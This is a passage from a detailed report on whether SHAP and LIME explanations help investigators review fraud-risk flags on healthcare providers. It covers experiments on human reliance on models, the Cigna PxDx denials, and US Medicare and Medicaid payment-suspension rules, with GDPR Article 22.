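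Costa found a more convincing benefit by accident. The explanations showed that the model was flagging some legitimate claims only because they were rare, so the team began filtering these out before review. Costa reports that this significantly raised the share of correct flags, but the calculation assumes that every filtered claim was a false alarm, so the share was bound to rise. The filter is still sensible because it spares the specialist pointless work. In this case, the explanations helped the people who maintain the model rather than the person deciding on a claim.

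*Data Mining to Predict and Prevent Errors in Health Insurance Claims Processing* (Kumar, Ghani and Mei, 2010) describes a system built for US health insurers that predicted which claims contained payment errors. These were insurers' mistakes, not fraud, but the auditors' task was similar because they also had to open a flagged claim and find out what, if anything, was wrong with it. Each claim took from 20 minutes to more than an hour to review. Before this system, most auditors got no hint about why a claim might be wrong.

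The system used a linear model and gave each field of the claim an influence score, equal to the field's value times its weight in the model. For a linear model, this is the same as a Shapley value with a baseline of zero. The auditors saw a normal claim form with the most influential fields highlighted, more strongly for higher scores. They could click on a highlighted field to mark it as not the cause of the error, or highlight another field that was. This comes close to what the card-fraud analysts asked for, because the explanation appears on the data it refers to.

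Auditors checked a sample of the highest-scoring claims and found errors in 65 percent, compared with 5 to 10 percent for the insurers' existing methods. The checks took three person-days, at 20 minutes to an hour per claim, so the sample probably contained between 24 and 72 claims. With a sample that small, the true rate could be 10 or even 20 points lower, but it would still be several times the rate for the existing methods.

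This is good evidence that the model ranks claims well. No auditor reviewed the same kind of claims without highlighting, so the highlighting may have contributed little or nothing to the result. The researchers designed it to save time but don't report whether it did. Ghani later worked on the 2022 card-fraud experiment, which included the comparison that the claims project lacked.

*An interactive machine-learning-based electronic fraud and abuse detection system in healthcare insurance* also says that a visualisation tool greatly shortens the search for facts after the system flags a claim. Such a tool can save time simply by putting records in one place, so this doesn't show that giving reviewers the reasons for a score would save time.

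No published controlled trial appears to have compared investigators' reviews of healthcare providers with and without SHAP or LIME. Costa's thesis reports the only randomised comparison on healthcare claims, but it involved one specialist making quick decisions, with no independent check of the answers. Nobody seems to have tested LIME or placebo explanations with claims reviewers.

### When an error stops a clinic's income

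A healthcare trial would need its own measure of cost because Percent Dollar Regret reflects retail sales, where a wrongly declined customer can often pay with another card. Under its weights, an analyst reviewing orders of equal value should decline any with more than a 21 percent chance of fraud, the point at which 3 times the chance of fraud equals 0.8 times the chance that the order is legitimate.

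Unlike a shopper whose card is declined, a clinic whose payments are suspended has no ready alternative. If the suspension cuts off most of its income, the clinic may have to dismiss staff or close, even if the insurer later releases the money. Its patients also lose care, a harm that a merchant's accounts would not include. But a fraudulent supplier that nobody stops can go on billing for months, and the loss then depends on how fast it bills and how much the insurer can recover.

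Suppose, with invented figures, that a missed fraudulent supplier costs the insurer $1.2 million before someone else catches it. Suspending an honest clinic has a 20 percent chance of closing it, and a closure does $2 million of harm to its owners, staff and patients. The expected harm of a wrongful suspension is $400,000, so suspension makes sense once the chance of fraud exceeds 25 percent. If the clinic has only a few weeks of savings and the chance of closure is 60 percent, the threshold rises to 50 percent. The measure would therefore have to vary with the provider's finances and with the action, since asking for medical records does far less harm to an honest clinic than suspending it.

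Whether explanations help could also depend on how harmful each type of mistake is. In the 2022 experiment, analysts who saw LIME explanations declined fewer legitimate orders than those who saw only the score, but they also missed more fraud. Counted per order, this left the merchant worse off. LIME would be better than the score alone if wrongly stopping an honest party did more than about half as much harm as missing a fraudulent one, as it might for a fragile clinic. For TreeSHAP, a wrongful stop would have to do about 1.4 times as much harm as a missed fraud. These differences were not statistically significant, and random features would also look better than the score alone if the two mistakes were about equally harmful. A healthcare trial would therefore still need placebo explanations to distinguish the effect of good explanations from that of anything that makes reviewers more lenient.

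Such a trial would need about 390 fraudulent cases in each group to have a good chance of detecting a ten-percentage-point change in the share of fraud caught. If 15 percent of the cases were fraudulent, each group would need roughly 2,600 cases. The total of 5,200 is about two-thirds of the number of providers that CMS had under investigation in 2025. A trial could be much smaller if it measured only the hours per investigation, or how often investigators could settle a case with the first records they requested.

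## How explanations change reviewers' trust in a flag

Reliance is how far a reviewer's decision follows the model's score. Every decision on a flag falls into one of four cells:

| | Investigator follows the flag | Investigator overrides the flag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flag is right | Appropriate reliance: pursues a supplier that billed for catheters it never delivered | Under-reliance: closes the lead on that supplier |
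| Flag is wrong | Over-reliance: pursues an honest clinic | Appropriate reliance: closes the lead on that clinic |

How often people agree with a model doesn't properly measure their reliance on it, because they may have reached the same view without it. Many experiments therefore record people's judgements before and after they see the model's advice. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) count a "positive consultation" when correct advice turns a wrong judgement into a right one, and a "negative consultation" when wrong advice turns a right judgement into a wrong one.

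Trust is an attitude, and researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire. Trust can differ from reliance. For example, an investigator with a long queue might distrust the risk score but follow it anyway.

### More agreement without more accuracy

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an investigator reviews 100 flags, of which 50 are right and 50 are wrong:

| | Right flags followed | Wrong flags followed | Agreement with the model | Correct decisions |
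| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score only | 35 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 55% | 65% |
| Score and explanation | 42 of 50 | 27 of 50 | 69% | 65% |

Because of the explanation, the investigator follows seven more correct flags and seven more wrong ones, so agreement rises by 14 points and accuracy stays the same. A vendor could cite the higher agreement as evidence that users trust the tool, although the investigator now suspects seven more honest providers.

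In general, if a share p of flags is right, and an explanation raises the share of right flags followed by a points and the share of wrong flags followed by b points, then

change in accuracy = p × a − (1 − p) × b

In the base-rate example with 1,000 fraudulent providers per 100,000, only 23 percent of flags were right. An explanation that raised reviewers' acceptance of both right and wrong flags by 14 percentage points would lower their accuracy by almost eight points. To improve accuracy, it would have to raise acceptance of right flags more than three times as much as acceptance of wrong ones.

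### Two experiments on wrong advice

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) identified a weakness in earlier research that the formula helps explain. Several experiments had reported that people decide better with explanations, but the models in those experiments were much more accurate than the people. Anything that made people agree with the model more often would have improved accuracy, and letting the model decide alone would have improved it further.

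Bansal and colleagues instead chose tasks on which people and models were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 online workers, and about 100 per condition passed the screening. Some judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, with LIME highlighting the words that influenced the model. Others answered law school admission questions, with explanations written by a person. Participants learned after each answer whether they were right and earned bonuses for accuracy.

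On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82 percent of the time and the model 84 percent. People who saw the model's answer and its confidence were right 89 percent of the time, and 88 percent when LIME highlights were added. Explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy on any of the three tasks, but on the beer reviews and the admission questions, they raised accuracy when the model was right and lowered it when the model was wrong.

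Bansal and colleagues also tested highlights that one of them had picked by hand. These did not significantly improve accuracy either, so LIME's choice of words does not fully explain why the highlights failed. Book reviews were a partial exception, where explanations helped people by about five points when the model was wrong. Most of the model's mistakes on those reviews were obvious to people working alone, so participants may have learned to discount its advice.

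In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) ran a similar test with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The clinicians read case descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. They saw two cases without a model, then three with a standard model's predictions and three with a deliberately biased model's predictions. About half also saw explanations, which marked the parts of the chest X-ray that the model had used.

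Without any model, the clinicians were right 73.0 percent of the time. The table shows how that changed, in percentage points:

| Model | Predictions only | Predictions and explanations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The explanations recovered about two points of the 11-point drop caused by the biased model, which was not a statistically significant improvement. The confidence interval runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so a moderate benefit is still possible.

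The explanations were meant to reveal the model's bias. They showed that it relied on irrelevant signs, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that her team had expected clinicians to notice this and stop relying on the predictions. Most of the lost accuracy came from false positives, in which clinicians diagnosed conditions that patients did not have.

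These clinicians answered a web survey and had no patient to examine. Still, the result gives less reason to expect that readers will recognise a bad model from a faithful attribution. If the same holds for claims review, an investigator might see a provider's enrolment number at the top of an explanation panel and follow the flag anyway. Checking for such features before the model goes into use is safer than expecting investigators to catch them.

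### Why a list of reasons can persuade

One proposed mechanism is that people take the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence. Matschak and colleagues tested this with 200 people recruited online, who judged whether each of 12 used cars was worth more than $15,000. Participants received advice from a random forest, and about half also saw SHAP values. The model was normally 98 percent accurate, but the researchers altered some inputs so that half of its advice was wrong.

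People who found the model more transparent also tended to think it more competent and to hold it more responsible for the result. Both beliefs went with more negative consultations. In the statistical model, the association between transparency and negative consultations has three parts:

| Path from transparency to negative consultations | Size |
| --- | --- |
| Direct | −0.255 |
| Through trust in the model's competence | +0.211 |
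| Through responsibility shifted to the model | +0.217 |
| Total | +0.173 |

Seeing how a model works may help people reject bad advice but also make them less inclined to check advice. But the researchers randomised only whether people saw SHAP values, not how competent they thought the model was. The correlation between seeing SHAP values and negative consultations was 0.105, below the threshold of about 0.14 for statistical significance with 200 people. The experiment gives a plausible account of over-reliance but doesn't show that SHAP caused any.

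Presentation can affect trust too. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) compared SHAP with a simpler method among members of the public and medical students. Format often mattered more than content, and people tended to prefer text. Investigators might therefore trust a fluent sentence about a supplier's growth more than a bar chart of the same SHAP values.

An explanation panel may also affect reviewers by directing their attention to the features it lists and away from everything else. Weerts and colleagues found evidence that panels draw attention to the listed features, but not that they draw it away from other information. That doesn't settle whether panels do so in fraud review, where the missing fact, such as a kickback, may never have been in the data.

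Reviewers may also look for records that confirm the listed reasons. For example, they might pull a supplier's monthly totals, find the growth listed in the panel, and feel surer of fraud. Many of the heart specialists and other staff interviewed in *Prescribing a dose of transparency* showed a related habit. They liked SHAP because its top features matched their clinical experience, although one admitted to not knowing what a SHAP value was. None of the experiments described here let reviewers choose which further records to request, so the effect on an investigator's search is untested.

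The last mechanism is the effort it takes to check an explanation. When reviewers don't have time to check the reason given for a flag, the easy choices are to accept or ignore it. If they can check it at a glance, the explanation can help them catch a mistake.

### When explanations helped

The best evidence for quick checking comes from *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024), which reports two randomised experiments with professionals. All of them saw a model's score, and half also saw a heatmap, an image overlay that marks where the model found a problem.

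In the first experiment, workers at a Siemens electronics factory each inspected 200 product images for defects. In the second, 113 American radiologists each checked 50 chest X-rays for lung lesions. Balanced accuracy in the table is the average of the accuracy on faulty and faultless cases:

| | Factory: score only | Factory: with heatmap | Radiology: score only | Radiology: with heatmap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
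| Correct predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |

The heatmap reduced both under-reliance and over-reliance among the factory workers without slowing them down. Supporters of explanations hope for this result, which would improve accuracy however often the model was right.

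The radiologists also became more accurate, but they overruled fewer of the model's mistakes. Their accuracy rose because they followed more of its correct predictions, and this model was right far more often than wrong. If only 23 percent of its predictions had been right, as in the fraud example, the same changes in behaviour would have lowered accuracy by about three percentage points.

The difference probably arose because the factory workers could compare the marked spot with a photograph of a faultless product. They needed about five seconds per image. A radiologist can look at the marked area just as quickly, but may still be unsure whether the shadow there is a lesion. The factory model was also more accurate, which may also explain part of the difference.

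A SHAP panel for a flagged provider is probably more like the X-ray than the circuit board. An investigator can confirm the growth in catheter claims in seconds, but finding out whether patients received the catheters takes days of calls. A rule that flags a doctor for billing more than 24 hours of care in one day is more like the circuit board, since the bills show the problem.

Other positive results need careful interpretation. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) re-analysed an experiment in which people tried to spot deceptive text. LIME highlights improved their decisions, but so did highlights on random words. People did poorly at this task without help, which left a lot of room for improvement, and the effect of random highlights suggests that some of the gain did not come from the content of the explanation. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth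 strep throat screening* reports a gain for clinicians, but every piece of advice in the experiment was correct, so a clinician who always agreed with it would have scored 100 percent.

Doctors may also get most of the benefit from the prediction itself. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 percent with a model's prediction. It reached 88.5 percent when an explanation was added, but this further increase was not significant. The review rated only eight of the studies it covered, or 15.7 percent, as having a low risk of bias.

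### The pooled evidence

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. They measured effects with Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual results. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23).

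Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference to either result. The effect of combining people with AI depended on which was better at the task alone. When people were better, the combination outperformed both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the model.

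Their newer analysis, *AutoAnalysis* (October 2026), reaches a different result on explanations. It covers 420 papers, and AI agents searched for the papers, screened them and extracted the data. Studies in which the AI provided explanations showed larger gains for people working with AI over people working alone (p = 0.002). The analysis reports no such association under the stricter test, which compares the person and AI together with whichever of them performs better alone.

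The two findings conflict less than they appear to, because the 2026 analysis includes only generative AI and excludes simple predictive models like those that score claims. A language model's written explanation can contain facts or arguments that the user lacked, while a SHAP list only divides the score among the model's inputs. Both analyses also compare results across experiments, so tasks and participants vary along with the explanations. The 2024 result is more relevant to risk scores, although most of its experiments did not involve fraud.

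### Auditors and caseworkers

The evidence so far mostly concerns people who follow models too readily. Professional auditors may have the opposite problem. Commerford and Holman (2022), in *Evidence specificity and auditors' heuristic responses to human and non-human specialists*, cite early evidence that auditors discount contradictory evidence more heavily when they believe it came from an AI system rather than a human specialist. In a survey by the software company Caseware, 88 percent of auditors said that AI tools risk undermining professional judgement, according to Peecher, Pietsch and colleagues (2026), in *What's Really Behind AI Aversion in Auditing?*

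If investigators share this reluctance, an explanation that makes them rely more on flags could help, provided enough of the flags are right. An agency would need to know whether its staff rely on flags too much or too little before deciding if more persuasive explanations would help.

Training might protect against over-reliance on AI. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US Military Academy with members of the public on identification tasks. When the AI was wrong about an easy item, the cadets had an estimated 8.3 percent chance of following it, against 18.2 percent for the public. But cadets differ from the public in many ways besides training, and people can see the AI's mistake on an easy item, so this is weak evidence that training would protect investigators facing an ambiguous billing pattern.

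Child protection is the work most like that of claims investigators, as staff also decide which reports to investigate with too little time and incomplete records. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial (N = 4,681) in a US county, where teams of about five workers discussed each reported family. For a random set of families, the teams could consult a score from 1 to 20 that predicted the risk of removal to foster care, and did so in at least 73 percent of decisions.

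Access to the score reduced children's hospital admissions for injury by 21 percent without increasing the total number of investigations. Investigations of high-scoring children did not increase, so the workers were not simply following the score. Notes from their discussions suggest they paid more attention to facts outside the model, such as family structure and recent changes at home. Grimon and Mills think the tool saved workers the effort of piecing together a family's history and left more time for the current allegation.

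The trial tested access to a score, so it provides no evidence that adding a list of reasons would have helped further. It shows that professionals can use a score well without an attribution panel when they understand its inputs and have information of their own. Investigators also have their own information, from site visits and calls to patients, so a similar benefit is plausible for them. However, this is an inference from a different service and a different kind of harm.

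Explanations can have an effect only if people read them. *Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling* reports that 82 of 156 nurses regularly looked at the SHAP explanations of their work schedules at one hospital. In the experiment in *Preference for Explainable AI*, participants acted as loan officers and chose what information to see. About 80 percent asked for the risk scores but only about 45 percent asked for the explanations, according to a summary from Harvard. Participants whose bonus depended on repayment tended to avoid explanations that might reveal discrimination. An agency that judged investigators by how much money they stopped from being paid out could conceivably give them a similar reason to avoid explanations.

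### Remedies that researchers have tried on people

Bansal and colleagues designed a remedy called adaptive explanations. When the model's confidence was high, the screen highlighted words that supported its answer. When its confidence was low, the screen also highlighted words that supported the opposite answer. People agreed with the model less often in the low-confidence cases, as intended, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. When they doubted the model, they still had to find the right answer themselves.

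In the same experiment, people who saw only the model's answer and its confidence did about as well, and they did better than either people or the model alone on all three tasks. The researchers had first calibrated the review models' confidence, so that answers given with 80 percent confidence were right about 80 percent of the time. A fraud score needs the same calibration before an investigator can read it that way, and Medicare's score gives only a relative probability.

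The benefit of rewriting SHAP explanations in clinical language is less certain. *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations reveals effects on clinical decision* (2025) found that doctors accepted advice more often with a clinical explanation than with SHAP values or the result alone. However, accepting advice more often does not necessarily make decisions more accurate, and a clear explanation of a wrong flag could do more harm than an unclear one.

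Another approach is to ask reviewers for a judgement before showing them the advice. Psychologists call this kind of prompt a cognitive forcing function, because it makes people think before they can defer. *To Trust or to Think*, a 2021 experiment, found that such prompts can reduce over-reliance, but they don't eliminate it. Matschak and colleagues recorded an initial judgement from every participant. Over 12 tasks, participants still switched from a correct answer to a wrong one about once on average, and from a wrong answer to a correct one 0.6 times. Because no group skipped the initial judgement, the experiment can't show whether that step helped. Matschak and colleagues also recommend warning reviewers about the limits of explanations and requiring a written justification for accepting them, but they did not test any of these measures, including the initial judgement.

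In claims review, a provider usually reaches the investigator's queue because of a flag, so the investigator can infer that the model flagged the provider even when the score is hidden. An agency could get closer to an independent judgement by mixing in closed cases with known outcomes, including honest providers that the model never flagged. The investigator would record a view from the billing records, see the score and the explanation panel, and decide again. Counting how many decisions changed from wrong to right, and how many from right to wrong, would show whether the panel corrected more mistakes than it caused. Because these cases are closed, the test would not require a new inquiry into any honest provider.

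## Who answers for a decision based on a flag

When a payer stops a clinic's income, the clinic will want to know who decided that and why. CMS's remark that explainable AI makes enforcement accountable seems to rest on an argument with four steps:

1. A person, not the model, decides what to do about the flag.
2. That person has seen the model's reasons for the score.
3. Someone who has seen those reasons can justify the decision.
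4. Someone who can justify the decision can answer for it.

The argument is attractive because the payer keeps its model and a person's name still goes on the decision. But SHAP and LIME can supply only the reasons for the score, and those reasons may misdescribe the model or change between runs. The payer's review process and the law determine whether anyone considers the reasons, whether they justify a suspension, and whether the provider has anywhere to complain.

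### Whether a person decides

The best-known example of nominal human review comes from ordinary claim denials, not fraud. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023), an investigation for ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, describes PxDx, a system at the American health insurer Cigna. PxDx compared the procedure on each claim with the diagnosis and picked out pairs that Cigna did not accept. Company doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. Over two months in 2022, they rejected more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

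Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said PxDx is a simple tool for matching codes, does not use AI, and speeds up payment for routine tests. It also said the reviews happen after treatment, so no patient is refused care. Patients filed a class action in a federal court in California in July 2023. In March 2025 the judge dismissed some claims and let others go ahead. A court takes the plaintiffs' allegations as true at that stage, so the ruling did not settle whether the reviews were adequate.

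PxDx did not need SHAP values to explain its selections. "This test does not match this diagnosis" is a complete and faithful account of why the system selected a claim. If the reporting is right, the doctors had that explanation available and still made no decision of their own. A better attribution method would not have changed that, but more time per claim or a rule requiring the doctor to open the file might have.

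CMS's "war room" for high-risk cases spends far longer on each one. Between its launch in March 2025 and the end of that year, its work led CMS to suspend more than $1.8 billion in payments to 249 providers and suppliers, according to *Crushing Fraud*, the agency's annual report. At two three-hour meetings a week, the group would have met for roughly 250 hours, or about an hour for each suspended provider. The meeting time per provider is lower if the group also discussed providers it decided not to suspend, but staff spend additional time on the cases before a meeting.

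An hour-long meeting with a lawyer and an investigator gives a person enough time to make a decision, but whether they actually make one depends on the information they have. Sarah Harvey, a director at GAO, told FedScoop that a human in the loop matters because staff can consider the full context before they stop payments. If the people in the meeting had only a risk score and its attribution, they would have no more context than the model had.

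CMS later revoked the billing privileges of 127 of the 249 providers, or 51 percent, which suggests that many of the suspensions were justified. The 51 percent is not an accuracy rate, because CMS decided both the suspensions and the revocations, and some of the other 122 providers may still have been under investigation at the end of the year.

### From the model's reasons to a justification

An investigator might write in a case file, "Payments suspended because claims grew by 900 percent, the main factor in the risk score." Even if this is true, it gives no ground for suspecting fraud beyond the growth itself. Honest and fraudulent suppliers can get the same panel, as in the base-rate example.

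van den Berg, Gerlings and colleagues (2023), in *The Role of Explainable AI in Fraud Detection of Insurance Claims*, a study of Dutch insurers, mention a proposal to train a separate model that helps investigators tell correct flags from mistaken ones. In the Dutch process they describe, a fraud investigator decides independently whether a claim is fraudulent and has to collect legal evidence for or against it. The score determines which claims reach the investigator, and the evidence has to justify what happens next.

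The people who might ask for an explanation also want different things from it:

| Who asks | What they need to find out | What an attribution can contribute | What else they need |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Investigator | Which records to request, and whether the flag is a mistake | The features that raised the score | The data behind those features, and time to check them |
| Accused provider | What the payer thinks it did, and how to answer | At most, the billing pattern that drew attention | The claims and dates in question, and someone who will read the reply |
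| Appeal body or court | Whether the payer had legal grounds and followed its procedure | A record of why the investigation began | The evidence, the rule applied, and the name of whoever decided |

An investigator reviewing the catheter supplier can use "growth +0.34" immediately by asking for delivery records. The figure is less useful to the supplier, which could reply that it took over a competitor's customers but can't dispute the 0.34 and doesn't know whether anyone has accused it of inventing deliveries. A judge would want to know what the patients said when investigators called them.

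An attribution matters to a court if the dispute is about the model itself. If a clinic alleges that the model penalises providers in poor districts, the judge or an expert will need the features, the baseline and probably the model. A saved attribution panel for one clinic would be a small part of that evidence.

### What US law requires before payments stop

According to GAO, CMS holds that it can't deny a claim based on analytics alone. Denying a claim means deciding that Medicare doesn't owe the money, and a provider's risk score can't show that. Staff need to find that the claim breaks a coverage rule or that the medical records don't support it.

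Suspending payments requires much less, because a suspension only postpones the decision. Bloomberg Law's *Suspended Without a Net* sets out the two grounds in the Medicare regulation, 42 CFR 405.371. One is reliable information that Medicare has overpaid the provider or that future payments may be wrong. The other is a "credible allegation of fraud". CMS must consult the health department's inspector general before it suspends payments on the second ground.

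An allegation of fraud can come from any source, and the regulations give "claims data mining" as one example, according to Streamline Verify's *The Impact of the ACA's "Allegations of Credible Fraud" Rule*. It counts as credible if it has "indicia of reliability". For Medicaid, the joint federal and state programme for people with low incomes, CMS also expects the state to have reviewed the allegation thoroughly in a preliminary investigation and to act judiciously case by case, according to a summary on JD Supra.

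So the limit on analytics protects a provider less than it appears to. CMS could not refuse any of the catheter supplier's claims on the basis of the model's 0.74 score, but it could withhold payment on all of them if the billing pattern, together with investigators' other findings, amounted to a credible allegation. GAO reports that a pattern consistent with known schemes can help investigators suspend payments to a provider quickly.

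Neither regulation sets a numerical threshold for how reliable an allegation must be. In the base-rate example, the chance of fraud was 23 percent based on the flag alone and about 85 percent after calls to patients. Few people would call the flag alone reliable, yet an attribution could make it look like a reasoned allegation. An agency that wants its suspensions to hold up when challenged would do better to require at least one finding from outside the model.

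Officials have less choice under Medicaid. Under 42 CFR 455.23 (reproduced by CustomsMobile), the state agency must suspend all Medicaid payments once it determines there is a credible allegation and an investigation is pending, unless it finds good cause not to. The agency must also refer the case for investigation by the next business day, according to HHS OIG's *Challenges Appear to Limit States’ Use of Medicaid Payment Suspensions*. A state that fails to suspend payments can lose federal funding for them, so officials have a financial reason to treat doubtful allegations as credible.

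Investigators use their judgement about consequences when they consider whether there is good cause not to suspend payments. Taft's *CMS's New Payment Suspension Authority* lists the exceptions that CMS first proposed for Medicare, which include a request from law enforcement, a better remedy such as an injunction, and a risk to patients' access to care. The Medicaid rule has similar exceptions, which Wisconsin DHS quotes in its guidance. A fraud score shouldn't depend on whether a clinic is the only one within 50 miles, so an attribution won't show this.

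### Notice and rebuttal

A Medicare provider generally gets 15 days' notice of a payment suspension, but CMS or its contractor can shorten or skip the notice period. In fraud cases, the notice usually arrives after payments have stopped. According to *Fraud Charge Can Lead to Suspension of Medicare Payments* in Becker's Hospital Review, the provider can't appeal but has 15 days to send a rebuttal, and the contractor is supposed to respond within another 15 days. Few providers send a rebuttal, and it rarely succeeds.

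Suspensions typically last 180 days, and CMS can extend them. Under the regulation, 18 months without a resolution is good cause to end a suspension in a fraud case, unless the inspector general is considering the case or the Justice Department asks for more time.

Under Medicaid, the state normally has to notify the provider within five days of the suspension. CMS's *Credible Allegations of Fraud Part 2* (2015), a training dialogue, shows how little the notice may contain. A provider's lawyer complains that it doesn't say exactly what her client did wrong. The state official replies that he has to avoid undermining the fraud investigators. The notice gives the general allegation that the agency has identified claims that appear to be false, and says that the client can submit written evidence.

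That evidence is hard to choose without knowing which claims are in doubt. A supplier with 5,000 deliveries might send receipts for the wrong 200. The notice need not include the score or its attribution either, so the person whom a mistaken flag would hurt most may never see the panel meant to make the decision accountable.

State law can give providers more recourse. Louisiana's *La. Admin. Code tit. 50 § I-4181* lets officials suspend payments without warning but entitles the provider to an administrative review afterwards. Such reviews show what a justification has to contain. According to JD Supra's summary, which uses data from 2014, state Medicaid agencies told the federal inspector general that they had trouble showing enough evidence when providers appealed. A list of influential features would have been little help to the agencies in those appeals.

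Accountability for a decision requires an independent reviewer, and this is where Medicare's arrangement is weakest. A suspended provider's rebuttal goes back to the contractor that handled the suspension, and even a flawless explanation of the flag would not change that. ICD10monitor's *Credible Allegations of Fraud Yield Immediate Medicare Payment Suspension* argues for notice and a hearing before payments stop, and says that courts have split on the question.

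### The case for speed and the objections

The pace of Medicare suspensions has risen since 2025, when CMS imposed 537 and ended the year with $5.7 billion on hold. CMS's *Crushing Fraud Q1 2026* (2026) counts 327 suspended providers and suppliers in the first three months of 2026, a rate of about 1,300 a year. More than 200 of those suspensions applied to hospice and home health providers in California that CMS considers high-risk.

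The quarter's suspensions cover $187 million, or about $570,000 per provider, compared with about $7.2 million for each provider suspended through the war room in 2025. Part of the gap may exist because recent suspensions have had less time to build up withheld payments. If CMS is also moving on to smaller providers, each suspension saves less money, and an innocent provider probably has less in reserve.

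CMS argues that it must act fast because late recoveries often fail. It used to pay claims first and investigate later, and by then some providers had spent the money or disappeared. CMS's Jeneen Iwugo told FedScoop that before 2025 any legal risk was enough to stop an action. Her office now weighs the risk against the money at stake. CMS puts its Medicare savings from this work in fiscal 2025 at $41.9 billion, or $22.30 for every dollar spent, up from $26.3 billion a year earlier, according to HomeCare's *CMS CRUSH Proposed Rule Aims to Further Target Fraud Across Medicare, Medicaid* (2026).

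The catheter scheme supports the argument, since a few weeks' delay could have cost Medicare billions. But the return on investment is CMS's own estimate, covers far more than suspensions, and leaves out the harm that mistaken suspensions do to honest clinics and their patients. An agency that judged its programme by this number alone would have no reason to notice those mistakes.

Providers object mainly to how little they can find out. Law360's *CMS Healthcare Enforcement Initiatives May Cause Disruption*, written by provider-side lawyers, says CMS has not announced the method behind its newer "detect-and-deploy" enforcement, though it concedes that nobody would expect the agency to reveal it. It also asks which legal powers CMS is relying on. KFF Health News' *CMS' Authority To Kick Providers Out Of Medicare And Medicaid* (2026) cites a Modern Healthcare report that hospitals could face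 higher legal and administrative costs because CMS is expanding its powers without clearly explaining how providers could challenge its decisions.

Hospitals support fraud enforcement in principle. In a letter to CMS, the American Hospital Association (2026) asked for data-driven measures that add no needless paperwork and take into account that most providers act responsibly. Its main requests on AI are for openness about how private insurers use it, limits on their automated payment cuts, and independent physicians to review their coverage denials. Independent physician review is close to the safeguard missing from the reported PxDx reviews.

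Suspensions now also have consequences beyond traditional Medicare. In December 2025 CMS began sending lists of suspended providers to the private plans and state Medicaid agencies that cover patients' share of the bill. This closes a gap that the catheter suppliers exploited. GAO heard that private plans may have paid tens of millions of dollars towards that scheme. But a mistaken suspension can now lead other payers to stop paying too, and they will see the provider's name on a list without a risk score or the reasons for it.

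The proposed CRUSH rule (Comprehensive Regulations to Uncover Suspicious Healthcare) would extend this sharing. CMS asked for ideas in February 2026, received more than 500 comments, and announced the proposal on November 16. According to NCPA's *CMS issues proposed rule on program integrity for Medicare, MA, Medicaid, CHIP* (2026), private Medicare plans would have to refer suspected fraud to CMS, which is now voluntary. They would also have to report suspensions based on credible allegations for every type of provider, rather than only for pharmacies as they do now. Only 46 percent of plan contracts reported any suspected fraud in 2025, according to CMS figures cited in Henderson's *CMS Proposes CRUSH Medicaid Fraud Rule Targeting $90 Billion* (2026).

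CRUSH is still a proposal. Comments are due by January 19, 2027, and nothing takes effect until CMS publishes a final version. CMS estimates that the proposal would save $90 billion over ten years (Vaidya, 2026, *CMS proposes sweeping reforms to curb healthcare fraud*). None of the provisions that NCPA and Henderson list would require a payer to explain a model's score or give a suspended provider a fuller notice. CMS has already widened its power to revoke providers' Medicare billing privileges through a separate rule that covers the conduct of parent companies (LaPointe, 2026, *New CMS rule ties Medicare billing privileges to owner conduct*).

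### Europe's rules on automated decisions

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects. There are exceptions, and the regulation's preamble mentions fraud monitoring as a purpose for which national law may authorise such decisions. A self-employed doctor like those in the Belgian study could invoke the right, but a company that runs a clinic could not, because the right belongs to living people.

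A December 2023 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for a payer to argue that a human signature alone takes a decision outside Article 22. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and that the bank decided. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the other party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person.

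If a software company scores doctors and an insurer almost always stops paying those who score above 0.9, the same reasoning suggests that the score could count as the decision, whoever signs the letter. The ruling applies less clearly if the insurer runs the model itself, but the answer would still largely depend on whether the person who signed added any judgment of their own. A flag that only leads someone to read a file probably doesn't have a serious enough effect for the article to apply.

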